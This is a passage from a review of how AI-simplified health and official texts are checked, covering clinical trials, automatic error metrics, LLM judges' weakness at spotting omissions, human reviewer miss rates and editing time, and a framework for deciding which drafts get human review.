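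Target readers can still point out obstacles that specialists miss. The word-marking study shows this directly, but only for single words. To find an instruction that people can read but not carry out, testers need questions such as "What do you have to do now?" Testing comprehension with this group is feasible. In Säuberli's *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, people with and without intellectual disabilities read German texts on a tablet. The study used multiple-choice questions, difficulty ratings and response times to compare original texts with automatic and manual simplifications.

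### Two trials that check every summary

Two trials in Dresden are closer to how a careful hospital might use a model. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for both. AI-INFOCARE is for neurosurgery outpatients about to discuss a treatment, and AI-MEDTALK is for inpatients going home after an operation. The plan is to recruit 300 patients for each trial. Half receive a plain summary of their referral or discharge letter before they speak to the doctor, and the other half receive usual care without a summary.

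A system based on Claude 3.5 writes the summaries. A member of the study team, typically a physician or a medically trained researcher, then compares each one with the source and corrects it before the patient sees it. The reviewer follows a 12-item checklist that covers, for example:

- whether the diagnoses and procedures are correct
- whether the follow-up instructions are complete
- whether warnings have kept their urgency
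- whether the summary contradicts the source or invents anything

A second reviewer checks 10% of the summaries, and a log records the corrections. The log could be as valuable as the main results, because it would show how often, and why, summaries need correcting in a current workflow.

The main outcome of the trials is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. The only measure of understanding is one question about how well patients feel they understood the information, so the trials will not test what they actually understood. Patients also know whether they received a summary, and those who did may give better ratings because they got something extra. One of the researchers is affiliated with Simply Onno, the company that developed the system, and the protocol lists this as a potential conflict of interest. Hasani and colleagues expected to publish results in summer 2026,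 but none appear to have been published by early December.

### Measuring what the check adds

Whatever the results, the Dresden trials cannot show whether the human check was worth the effort. One group gets a summary *and* a check, while the other gets neither. If U is the average outcome under usual care, R the outcome with a raw summary and C the outcome with a checked one, the trials measure:

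C − U = (R − U) + (C − R)

The first term on the right is the benefit of having a summary at all, and the second is the benefit of the check. A good result could come entirely from the first term. The Turin studies measured something like R − U, but subtracting their result from the Dresden result would be meaningless because the letters, readers and outcomes differ.

To isolate C − R, researchers would have to give some readers the raw version of a summary and others the checked version. Sending real patients uncorrected medical information would be hard to justify, so volunteers could read letters about fictional patients, as volunteers did in Turin. A separate panel of experts would write the questions from the source and decide which facts matter most. The panel should also search both versions for errors, because mistakes that the reviewer misses remain in both and cancel out in C −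 R.

Such a trial would need many readers if it used ordinary letters, because most summaries may need no important correction. Suppose the reviewer corrects an important fact in one summary out of ten. A question about that fact is answered correctly by 80% of readers with the corrected version, but by only 20% with the raw version. For the other nine summaries, 80% answer correctly either way. The average is then 80% for checked summaries and 74% for raw ones. Researchers would need roughly 770 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

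A smaller trial would use only the summaries that the reviewer had changed. The expected difference for those summaries is 60 percentage points, so a few dozen readers would be enough. Multiplying the result by the share of summaries that needed a correction would give the average benefit. A correction log like Dresden's can supply that share.

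## Tests of automatic error checks

Having a person check every text, as in the Dresden trials, requires trained readers. Software could save much of that work if it could identify the texts that need human review. A false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a faulty text that the software passes reaches the target reader unchecked.

### Readability formulas

The simplest automatic check is a readability formula. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which Kumar and colleagues used to grade human-made documents, is:

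grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Take a line that could come from a medicine leaflet:

> Take the tablets only if your doctor tells you to.

The sentence with the condition has 10 words and 13 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.3 − 15.59, or about 3.7. "Take the tablets" has 3 words and 4 syllables, which gives about 1.3. Removing the condition improves the score by more than two school grades.

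"Take the tablets even if your doctor tells you not to" also scores about 3.7, although it is bad advice. The formula uses only the simplified text, so it cannot detect omissions, unsupported additions or distortions. An office can use it to find drafts with long sentences and long words, but a good grade does not show that a draft is accurate.

### Comparing the simplified text with another text

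SARI, the standard score in simplification research, compares the output with both the source and one or more human simplifications. It scores how well the words and short phrases that the system added, kept and deleted match the human choices, with a separate score for each operation, and averages the three scores. Suppose a human editor replaced "tells you to" in the leaflet with "says so", giving "Take the tablets only if your doctor says so". The output "Take the tablets" deletes "tells you to" and also "only if your doctor". Three of its seven deleted words match the editor's deletions, so the output gets partial credit for a dangerous cut.

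Something similar happens with whole documents. One of Condrey's systems in the 2026 SimpleText competition cut scientific abstracts to 28% of their length, which Condrey judged too short to preserve the facts. It still scored 43.96, compared with 47.43 for the team's best system, which worked sentence by sentence.

Additions can also leave SARI almost unchanged. In the 2025 competition, Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues found extra content at the end of 538 of 666 documents from a system that scored 42.92. Another system had extra content after only 17 of 9,160 sentences and scored 40.90. The researchers counted the additions automatically and call this method an imperfect proxy. *THM@SimpleText 2025* (2025) notes that sentences a model has made harder may also get higher SARI scores because they stay close to the original wording.

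SARI is also impractical for an office, which has no human simplification of a new letter to compare the model's version with. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) points out that each new language, subject or style needs new human references, and that a low score doesn't show what to fix.

BERTScore compares meanings rather than exact words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "pills" can match "tablets". But "14" and "40" are also similar words in similar surroundings, so a deadline with the wrong number barely lowers the score.

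Entailment-based checks test whether one text follows from another. AlignScore, for example, splits the source into passages and the output into sentences, finds the passage that best supports each sentence, and averages the scores. This should catch a condition dropped from within a sentence, since an unconditional instruction does not follow from a conditional one. It fails when the condition has its own sentence. If the source reads "Take the tablets for three days. Stop if you get a rash" and the output is "Take the tablets for three days", the whole output follows from the source, so the check does not detect the missing warning.

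Running the check in the other direction, to test whether each source sentence follows from the simplified text, would flag the missing warning, but also every sentence that the writer was right to cut.

| Measure | What it compares | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | Nothing; it counts words and syllables in the output | All three types |
| SARI | Words in the output, the source and human versions | All three, especially additions at the end and changes to a single word |
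| BERTScore | Word meanings in the output and one other text | Distortions of a single word, and short omissions or additions in a long text |
| Entailment checks | Each output sentence with the source | Omissions of whole statements, and some subtle distortions |

Such scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging one letter. In *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models*, Flesch-Kincaid, BERTScore and a version of SARI for documents helped with broad comparisons but agreed only partly with human ratings. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) trained a purpose-built score for German on ratings by language models, and it matched human judgements of meaning much more closely than SARI or BERTScore did. A score that matches average ratings more closely may still miss a single wrong sentence.

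### Detectors on the 2025 error collection

Vendeville and colleagues tested six existing tools on their 2,659 labelled simplifications. They used AUROC to measure how well each tool separated sentences with errors from sentences without. AUROC is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen faulty sentence as more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

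FactCC, which learned from artificial errors in summaries, did best with 0.68. QAGS and FEQA, which generate questions and compare the answers from the two texts, reached 0.51 and 0.52. BERTScore got 0.23, which the researchers describe as very low. But a value so far below 0.5 means that BERTScore ranked the sentences in reverse, probably because a high BERTScore indicates similarity, not an error. Reversing the ranking would give 0.77, better than FactCC. Even 0.77 may overstate how well BERTScore detects errors, because a tool can score well by recognising sentences that the system barely changed.

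For single types of error, the researchers used a score called AUPRC. A random ranking scores about as high as the share of sentences that have the error:

| Error | Random ranking | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shift | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Out-of-scope generation | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Faithfulness hallucination | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Loss of informative content | 0.20 | 0.23 |
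| Overspecification | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The tools did best, relative to chance, at detecting content that strayed from the source. They were hardly better than chance at detecting lost information, the most common error in the collection. The annotators disagreed with each other, which limits how closely any tool can match their labels.

### A score of 0.95 for flagging everything

In the 2025 SimpleText competition, teams had to identify "spurious" sentences, meaning those without a basis in the source. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes a small neural network that combined four signals: a classifier that read only the simplified sentence, a similarity score, an entailment model and the language model Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. When the system had access to the source, its F1 score was 0.95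 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of spurious sentences that are flagged.

However, 3,033 of the 3,379 test sentences were labelled "spurious". A program that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and therefore an F1 of 0.95. The system's AUROC was only 0.68. The entailment model on its own had an F1 of 0.46 because it flagged only 31% of the sentences labelled spurious.

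Some of those apparent failures may have been correct, because the labels are doubtful too. The organisers labelled a sentence spurious when a program found no match in the source for more than 10% of its words or pieces of words. By that rule, "Only take the pills when your doctor says so" is spurious, since four of its nine words are new, while "Take the tablets" is fine. The best team reached an F1 of 0.99 and an AUROC of 0.95, but a detector can do that by recognising rewording, which simplifications are supposed to contain.

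A second task used the human labels from the error collection, and the scores fell sharply. Marturi and Elwazzan's system, the best overall, had an F1 of 0.76 for recognising whether a sentence was free of errors, but only 0.30 for information errors and 0.37 for simplification errors. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues suggest that software could filter out the error-free sentences and people could examine samples of the rest. This approach is reasonable for estimating how many errors a system makes, but riskier for letters to real people, because nobody checks the faulty sentences that pass the filter.

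Software that repairs errors has side effects. Marturi and Elwazzan also asked Llama to correct simplified texts against their sources. In one comparison, the average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 7.8 to 13.0, so the correction undid much of the simplification. The organisers' count of sentences followed by extra content rose from 206 to 477 out of 9,160.

In the 2026 round, Condrey trained a detector on 350,000 labelled examples. It reached an F1 of 0.81 for deciding whether a document contained unfaithful or broken text, and the best team reached 0.82. Condrey's detector had scored 0.92 during development, so an office that tests a tool on familiar texts should expect worse results on new ones. The labels used to train the detector include no omissions. The detector also starts from each output sentence and looks for the most relevant source sentence, so it never checks a source sentence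 that has no counterpart in the output.

### Language models as judges

A newer approach asks a second language model, called a judge, to compare the original and simplified texts and find the problems. This needs no training data, and the judge can explain its answer. The best evidence on whether judges notice omissions comes from clinical notes, which AI programs now draft from recordings of consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested judges on notes with exactly one planted error.

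The researchers started with transcripts of 112 consultations and a note for each consultation, which they had checked for completeness. They made 293 versions of the notes with a fact missing and 202 with a fact added or altered. Eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model, covered every combination of three choices: whether to ask only about unsupported content or also about missing content, whether to request a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

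The first test measured how often a judge gave the faulty note a worse score than the correct version. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

An office has no correct version of a note to compare with, so how often a check flags single notes matters more. The best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A yes/no design that also asked about completeness flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

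For a judge that Fox and colleagues already used in practice, an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the score in the paired test only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.56. Letting a judge reason more had a larger effect, raising the score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes, but it also improved detection of additions, so the gap between additions and omissions remained. Two designs run on a Gemini model also scored lower on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96).

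Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can look up an invented sentence in the source but has nothing to look up when asked "is anything missing?"

### Listing the facts first

Detection of omissions improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?", which have definite answers.

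They did this in two ways. The first uses separate steps to extract the facts without access to the note, grade how serious the loss of each would be, and check them one by one. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second uses a single long prompt to have the model list and check the facts itself.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
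| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

This is a real improvement, but both methods still missed most of the omissions. The more expensive method also gives reviewers something specific to check, such as whether the note records the allergy, which takes much less time than rereading everything.

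Giving a judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised the result in the paired test only from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, the result reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

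The method with separate steps was also worse at finding additions (0.66 in the paired test), because an invented fact doesn't make any listed fact disappear. It therefore needs a second check that starts from the output. In 57 cases, a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of these cases and the single prompt caught four.

### From clinical notes to simplified letters

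The weakness probably carries over to simplification. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which models were given an original document and an edited version side by side. The models found insertions far more reliably than deletions. A judge that compares a housing letter with its simplified version faces the same difficulty.

The exact rates do not carry over to other texts, because Fox and colleagues planted the errors, one per note, and the rates changed even on other clinical notes. On 261 real notes from commercial products, the two methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no error. Some of these flags may have been correct, since that review could have missed omissions, but each method would still need new thresholds before use. Fox also works for Composo, a company that runs such judges, though the study's results do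 not make the standard product look good.

Omissions are also harder to detect in simplified text, because simplification deliberately removes far more of the source. When the researchers extended the rule from critical facts to supporting ones, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the complete notes. Checking an Easy Read letter against every fact in the source would produce even more false alarms, because the writer may rightly drop half the details.

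The list therefore has to contain only what this reader needs, and a model's unguided ratings of importance are a poor basis for it. When two models graded the same clinical details without guidance, their ratings barely agreed (kappa 0.18). With written criteria, agreement rose to 0.66, although the second comparison used a different pair of models and more items. An office has an advantage over a clinic because it sends the same kinds of letter repeatedly. Staff can write the list for a benefits notice once (the threshold, the deadline, the required form, and the consequence) and have software check every simplified version against it.

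### What software can flag, and what a clean result means

Some errors leave traces that even a simple program can find by comparing the two texts:

| What the program compares | An error it would flag | A harmless change it would also flag |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "Within 40 days" in place of "within 14 days" | "Almost 15 thousand" in place of 14,795 |
| Names | A vague phrase in place of the name of a benefit | The loss of a name that the reader doesn't need |
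| Negations and conditions, such as "not", "only" and "if" | "Take the tablets" | "Stay indoors" in place of "do not go outside" |
| Terms on the organisation's own list | "State plan" without a definition | A term that the text explains in other words |
| Items in lists | "Kidnapping, robbery, and more" | Two items that the writer has correctly merged |

These checks work because they point to a specific place in the text, which a reviewer can judge in seconds. The studies above did not measure how many errors these checks would catch.

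A flag from a good detector is much more informative than the absence of one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 simplified letters lack something important, and that the method with separate steps works as well on them as it did on the planted errors. It would flag about 25 of the 100 faulty letters and 24 of the 900 good ones, so roughly half of the flagged letters would have a real omission. About 75 of the 951 unflagged letters would also be faulty, so a clean result would lower a letter's chance of having an important omission only from 10% to about 8%.

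A low-risk score is most misleading when the simplified text agrees with its source but doesn't tell readers what they need to know. An entailment check would pass the kidney patient's warning about "anti-inflammatory pain medications", although the warning never names ibuprofen. Added definitions can cause false alarms. An entailment check would flag the wrong definition of SSI in Rodgers's Easy Read text, but it would also flag a correct one, because neither is in the article. A reviewer who has dismissed twenty flags on correct definitions may well dismiss the next flag too, even if that definition is wrong.

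## Studies of reviewers and editors at work

Software can flag a suspicious letter, but a person still has to find the error and correct it. The few studies of people doing this kind of work suggest that a single reader misses many errors, and that careful checking uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

### Errors that physicians sent to patients

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, edit them where necessary and send them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening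 complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the ketoacidosis error was missed by 15. Only one physician addressed all four. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, reports that physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each faulty draft without dealing with the error. An office that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those edited drafts as checked.

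In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant, since people tend to become more complacent as a tool becomes more reliable. That is plausible, but all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

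The miss rates do not transfer directly to simplified texts, because these drafts were replies and had no source text to match. A reviewer must make a diagnosis to recognise ketoacidosis, but can find a misspelled medicine in a simplified letter by checking the original. The working conditions are similar, since in both cases a busy professional reads fluent drafts that are mostly fine. The study also had a high rate of faulty drafts, at four in 18. If one letter in 200 has a dangerous error, a reviewer may approve letters for weeks before seeing one, and may be even less alert by then.

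### What a single reader finds

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied people whose only task was to assess accuracy, whereas the physicians were also trying to answer their patients. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers read chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They rated each answer as a whole and then judged it section by section. GPT-5 searched the same answers for errors. When readers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers separately decided whether the section contained an error.

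| Who decided what counts as an error | Errors that a single reader found | Reader's flags that were right | Errors that GPT-5 found | GPT-5's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 21% | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| Fact-checkers | 20% | 75% | 80% | 90% |

On average, a reader found about one error in five, and all three groups, including the medical professionals, missed most of the errors. The missed errors weren't all trivial, since the experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgments.

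Some features of the study make the readers look worse than they were. They were told that verifying references was not part of the task, and their verdicts on sections did not cover missing information, but the experts and fact-checkers sometimes counted faulty references and missing information as errors. The comparison also favours GPT-5, which had supplied many of the disputed sections, but new runs of GPT-5 and runs of Gemini also found far more errors than a single reader did. The experts never saw most of the errors that both the readers and GPT-5 missed, so the true detection rates may be lower for both.

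GPT-5's lead probably doesn't extend to omissions. Most of the confirmed errors were in statements that the answers contained, and Fox and colleagues found that models are much better at judging what a text contains than at detecting what is missing.

Combining perspectives uncovered more errors. Of the 834 sections sent to the experts and fact-checkers, 389 were sent only because GPT-5 had flagged them. But GPT-5 also missed errors that readers had caught. The final judges sometimes disagreed with each other, in 19% of cases when two medical experts saw the same section and in 33% when two fact-checkers did. This fits the low agreement in the error-labelling studies.

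Incomplete human checks can also make software look less accurate than it is. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all readers had agreed, just 2% of GPT-5's flags appeared to be right. The readers had unanimously marked only six sections as wrong, so nearly every real error that GPT-5 found counted as a false alarm. An office that tests a tool against its own reviewers' marks could reject it for finding errors the reviewers had missed.

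The overall ratings were unreliable too. Most of the longer answers that readers rated as fully accurate contained an error in at least one section. A reviewer who reads a simplified letter once and approves it as a whole is making a similar overall judgment.

### Why a fluent draft hides omissions

Suppose that a hospital leaflet contains these instructions:

> Do not drive for 24 hours after the sedation. An adult must stay with you overnight. Do not sign legal documents until the next day.

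The model produces:

> Do not drive for 24 hours after the sedation. Do not sign important papers until the next day.

A reviewer might naturally check the simplified text by matching each of its sentences to one in the source. Both sentences have a match, so the reviewer confirms everything on the page with no reason to look at the source sentence about the adult, which the simplified text omits. A nurse may supply the missing information from knowing that sedated patients shouldn't be alone, but a patient who lives alone may not know this.

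Starting from the source exposes the gap but takes longer, because the reviewer also has to consider every sentence the writer rightly cut.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, explains the difficulty in much the same way. In the research it cites, about 1.5% of the sentences in the notes were invented, and the notes wrongly left out 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% were rated as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Omissions still deserve attention because they are common and hard to see.

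A draft can also draw a reviewer's attention away from what it omits. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only improved the wording of the diet advice would not have asked that question.

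In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, but only 2% of drafts from small models without special prompts or training did. The equivalent in a simplified text would be a warning or exception that the model consistently leaves out. A reviewer who sees only the drafts might come to regard the omission as normal.

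### Post-editing at a German health publisher

Correcting a draft thoroughly takes hours, at least for health articles. The publisher Wort & Bild and the University of Hildesheim timed the work on 12 German texts for the magazine *Apotheken Umschau* (Ballwieser, Hörner and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Plain Language Translation in Health Communication*). Two models from SUMM AI produced drafts in Einfache Sprache (plain language). An editor corrected each draft, and a medical expert or scientific editor then reviewed the result.

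| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editing, average per text | 2 h 56 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Scientific review, average per text | 34 min | 21 min |
| Structural changes (in-depth disease guides) | about 406 | about 330 |
| Minor language errors | about 110 | about 65 |
| Serious problems with complex language | 55 | 12 |
| Content errors that editors caught | about 50 | about 20 |
| Further content issues that needed the expert | about 10 | about 11 |

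Editors spent the most effort on structure, reordering information, removing repetition and breaking up long lists. They could spot these problems without medical knowledge, but other errors were harder to recognise. For example, an article on night sweats listed insulinoma, an insulin-producing tumour of the pancreas, as a possible cause. Model 1 changed this to "Tumor im Bauch" ("tumour in the belly"), which is easier to read but could suggest to a worried reader that any abdominal tumour causes night sweats.

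The better model halved the editing time and more than halved the content errors that editors caught, but the number of issues that needed the expert hardly changed. With only 12 texts, this may be chance, but it suggests that a better model can save editors time without removing the need for a physician.

The time required also depended on the type of text. With Model 2, the whole process averaged 2 hours 21 minutes for in-depth disease guides and 1 hour 24 minutes for general health articles. Subtracting the editors' time leaves about 30 minutes of scientific review for a guide and 12 for a general article. An office that allowed 21 minutes for every review would rush the guides, where errors are most likely to matter.

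Ballwieser and colleagues report that the new process reduced the work from days to 4–5 hours per article and takes up to two-thirds less time than manual translation by external providers. The timed steps add up to less than 4–5 hours, perhaps because the publisher also prepares long articles before simplification. Another model shortens the source, and editors check the shortened version for completeness and invented content. If a fact were lost at this stage, comparing the simplified text with the shortened source would not reveal the loss, because the fact would be missing from both.

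The saving cannot be credited to AI alone, because the publisher moved the work in-house at the same time as it introduced AI drafts, and Ballwieser and colleagues did not time the in-house editors writing the same texts from scratch. They also don't report whether editors correcting the second model's version of a text had already seen that text, which would have made them faster.

The figures are for Einfache Sprache and should not be used to budget for Easy Read. Massa (2026), reviewing a guide that grew out of the same collaboration, reports that tools such as SUMM AI already handle Einfache Sprache fairly well, but that Leichte Sprache Plus, a slightly less strict form of Leichte Sprache, requires much deeper changes. Massa also relays the guide's warning that factual errors are especially laborious to correct because the editor has to recognise them first.

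### When editing takes longer than writing

Seegmiller and colleagues used a small language model to compare AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. The model counted the content that a clinician would have to add to the draft or delete from it to turn it into the clinician's own reply. The study did not time anyone, so it does not show whether editing AI drafts takes physicians longer than writing the messages themselves, as Dartmouth reports it may.

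Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best result, on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26 and interpret it as a 26% reduction in editing.

That interpretation assumes that adding and deleting take equal effort, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing a missing one. The score also counts every difference from one clinician's reply as an edit. When the researchers used another clinician's reply as the draft, the score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. A physician would probably keep many of a colleague's sentences, even if they would have written different ones themselves. Low scores therefore partly reflect personal style. The same could happen with simplified letters, since two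 good editors rarely simplify a letter in the same words. An editor who insists on their own phrasing can lose the time the draft saved.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, thinks that a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may be better off writing it from scratch. Burdick guesses that the share must fall below 30% for drafts to help substantially. Physicians who work with Burdick say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

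A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to write a plain version of a notice and 10 minutes to compare a finished draft with its source. Assume that rewriting a sentence takes as long as writing it. If the clerk has to rewrite 30% of the draft, the job takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes. At 75%, it takes 10 + 22.5 = 32.5 minutes, which is longer than starting from scratch.

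A reviewer who polishes the wording without comparing the simplified text with the original will finish sooner, so time savings are hard to interpret unless researchers also count the errors that remain. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, for example, the physicians who sent faulty drafts unedited presumably saved the most time.

Studies of physicians at work have found smaller time savings than physicians' impressions suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Access to GPT-4 drafts increased reading time, did not change the time spent replying, and made the replies longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds inconsistent time savings in practice, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced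 their burden. Nearly all drafts needed edits. The relief may be real, since correcting a text can be less tiring than writing one from scratch, but a manager can't use it to estimate how many letters a reviewer can check in a day.

Using a language model to simplify text may save more time than using one to draft short replies. A 50-word message takes little time to write, whereas a plain version of a long disease guide can take a specialist a day or more. But checking the plain version also takes longer, because the reviewer has to compare it with a longer source.

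### What readers marked and experts changed

Reviewers can also make a text worse for its readers. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, scientists and engineers from outside computer science read summaries of computing papers, both the originals and versions simplified by GPT-4o mini, and marked what they found difficult. Computer scientists then saw both versions with these marks and edited the simplified one. They completed 47 of the 92 summaries.

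The readers most often marked strings of nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms. They judged the model's version simpler in 70 of 92 comparisons. The experts' instructions were to keep technical terms where accuracy required them and to preserve the strength of the scientific claims. One summary describes a dictionary of English for use by computer programs:

| Original | GPT-4o mini | Expert |
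|---|---|---|
| "computational lexicon" | "computer-based dictionary" | "computational lexicon" |
| "not suitable" for generating text directly | "not easy to use" for this | "not directly suitable" |
| "approximately 38,000" | "about 38,000" | "approximately 38,000" |
| "detailed" information | "detailed" information | "extensive" information |

The expert was right to correct the second row, because "not easy" could lead a reader to try something that the original writer advised against. The first correction is defensible, since "computer-based dictionary" could mean one that people consult on a screen. But "about" was as accurate as "approximately" and easier to read. In the last row, the expert introduced a small distortion, because a dictionary can contain extensive information without being detailed.

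The experts' edits raised the average Flesch-Kincaid grade of the 47 summaries from 12.1 to 13.0. This fits the example, in which the expert restored the kind of terms that readers had found difficult. Nobody tested the edited versions with readers, so the study cannot show whether the corrections were worth the added difficulty.

The published similarity scores are less helpful for judging how much the model and the experts changed. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the model's versions averaged 0.949 against the originals and the experts' versions averaged 0.349. A score of 0.949 would mean that the model changed very little, which is hard to reconcile with a summary in which it reworded nearly every phrase.

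The order of the two groups probably contributed to the problem. The readers had finished before the experts began, so they could not object when an expert restored a hard word. The experts saw the readers' marks, but these showed only which phrases were difficult, not which replacements would be acceptable. An expert could instead keep "computational lexicon" and add "a dictionary that computer programs can use", which would satisfy both groups but make the sentence longer.

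### Aids for reviewers

The most obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians did on average, and their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss about 44% of the errors (2/3 × 2/3), and three will all miss about 30%. The real gain will usually be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Three-quarters of the physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, so two of them would both miss it at least 56% of the time.

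Reviewers with different knowledge should miss fewer of the same errors. The results from Wort & Bild fit this, since some content problems still needed the medical expert after an editor had spent hours on the text. Organisation B's two-analyst review follows the same principle. Ahrens and colleagues used a second checker with the same training as the first, but they don't report how many more errors the second check found.

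The second reviewer also has to do more than glance at the first one's corrections, because knowing that a colleague has approved a letter is another reason to trust it. Independent checks avoid this, but they take longer and someone has to settle the disagreements.

Specific comments can help even experts find errors. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts first judged each section on their own, then read objections from readers and GPT-5. Some experts who had seen no error, or had wanted to research the question, now accepted that there was one. They rated about half of these errors as major. However, a persuasive comment could also mislead experts, and the study cannot measure how often this happened because it used their final verdicts to define what counted as an error.

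Checklists should be most useful for catching omissions, since they tell the reviewer what to look for. The safety list used by Eisinger and colleagues and the fact-by-fact software checks by Fox and colleagues both suggest this. But neither study compared human reviewers with and without a list, so it is uncertain how much a list helps people. A list can also narrow reviewers' attention, so they may more easily miss an error in a fact that isn't on it.

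Placing the source beside the simplified text makes comparison quicker, but the reviewer may still check only the sentences that survived. For the sedation leaflet, a better display would start from the source and mark "An adult must stay with you overnight" as missing from the simplified text. The reviewer would then have to accept or reject the omission. Seegmiller and colleagues similarly suggest that, for replies to patients, software could tell the clinician what kind of content is missing instead of writing it. For the woman with nausea, that could be a reminder to ask about other symptoms.

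Tracked changes are less useful for comparing a source with its first simplified version, because a good simplification changes almost every sentence. They work better for later corrections, which are few enough to inspect one by one. With tracked changes, a plain-language editor could have seen that the expert had replaced "about" with "approximately" in the dictionary summary and changed it back.

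## Designs and rules for deciding what gets reviewed

Reviewers miss errors and run out of time, so an organisation that simplifies many texts has to choose which ones a person reads. Moreno and Martínez propose a detailed design for making this choice. Public authorities have issued simpler rules, and since August 2026 EU law has made the labelling of some AI-written texts depend on whether a person has reviewed them.

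### The framework, stage by stage

The framework is a loop that starts from evidence collected earlier, such as the words that older people and people with intellectual disabilities marked as difficult, and from annotated texts and the published standards.

A person then guides the model while it writes. They can ask for short, active sentences, have acronyms spelled out, reject a synonym, or correct a changed fact or number. Next, software scores the draft for readability, closeness to the source and structure, and trigger rules compare the scores with thresholds. One rule calls a reviewer if both of these conditions hold:

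readability > 80 and BERTScore < 0.85

The rule measures readability with the Fernández-Huerta score, a Spanish formula that gives easier texts higher numbers. BERTScore estimates how close two texts are in meaning. The rule is therefore meant to catch drafts that have become easy to read by departing from the source's meaning.

The reviewer works through a checklist and can edit the text, ask the model for a new version or approve it. The system can automatically approve texts that trigger no rule. The office then uses the reviewers' corrections to update the prompts, the rules or the model's training. If reviewers keep restoring the same official term, for example, the office can add it to a list of words that the model must keep.

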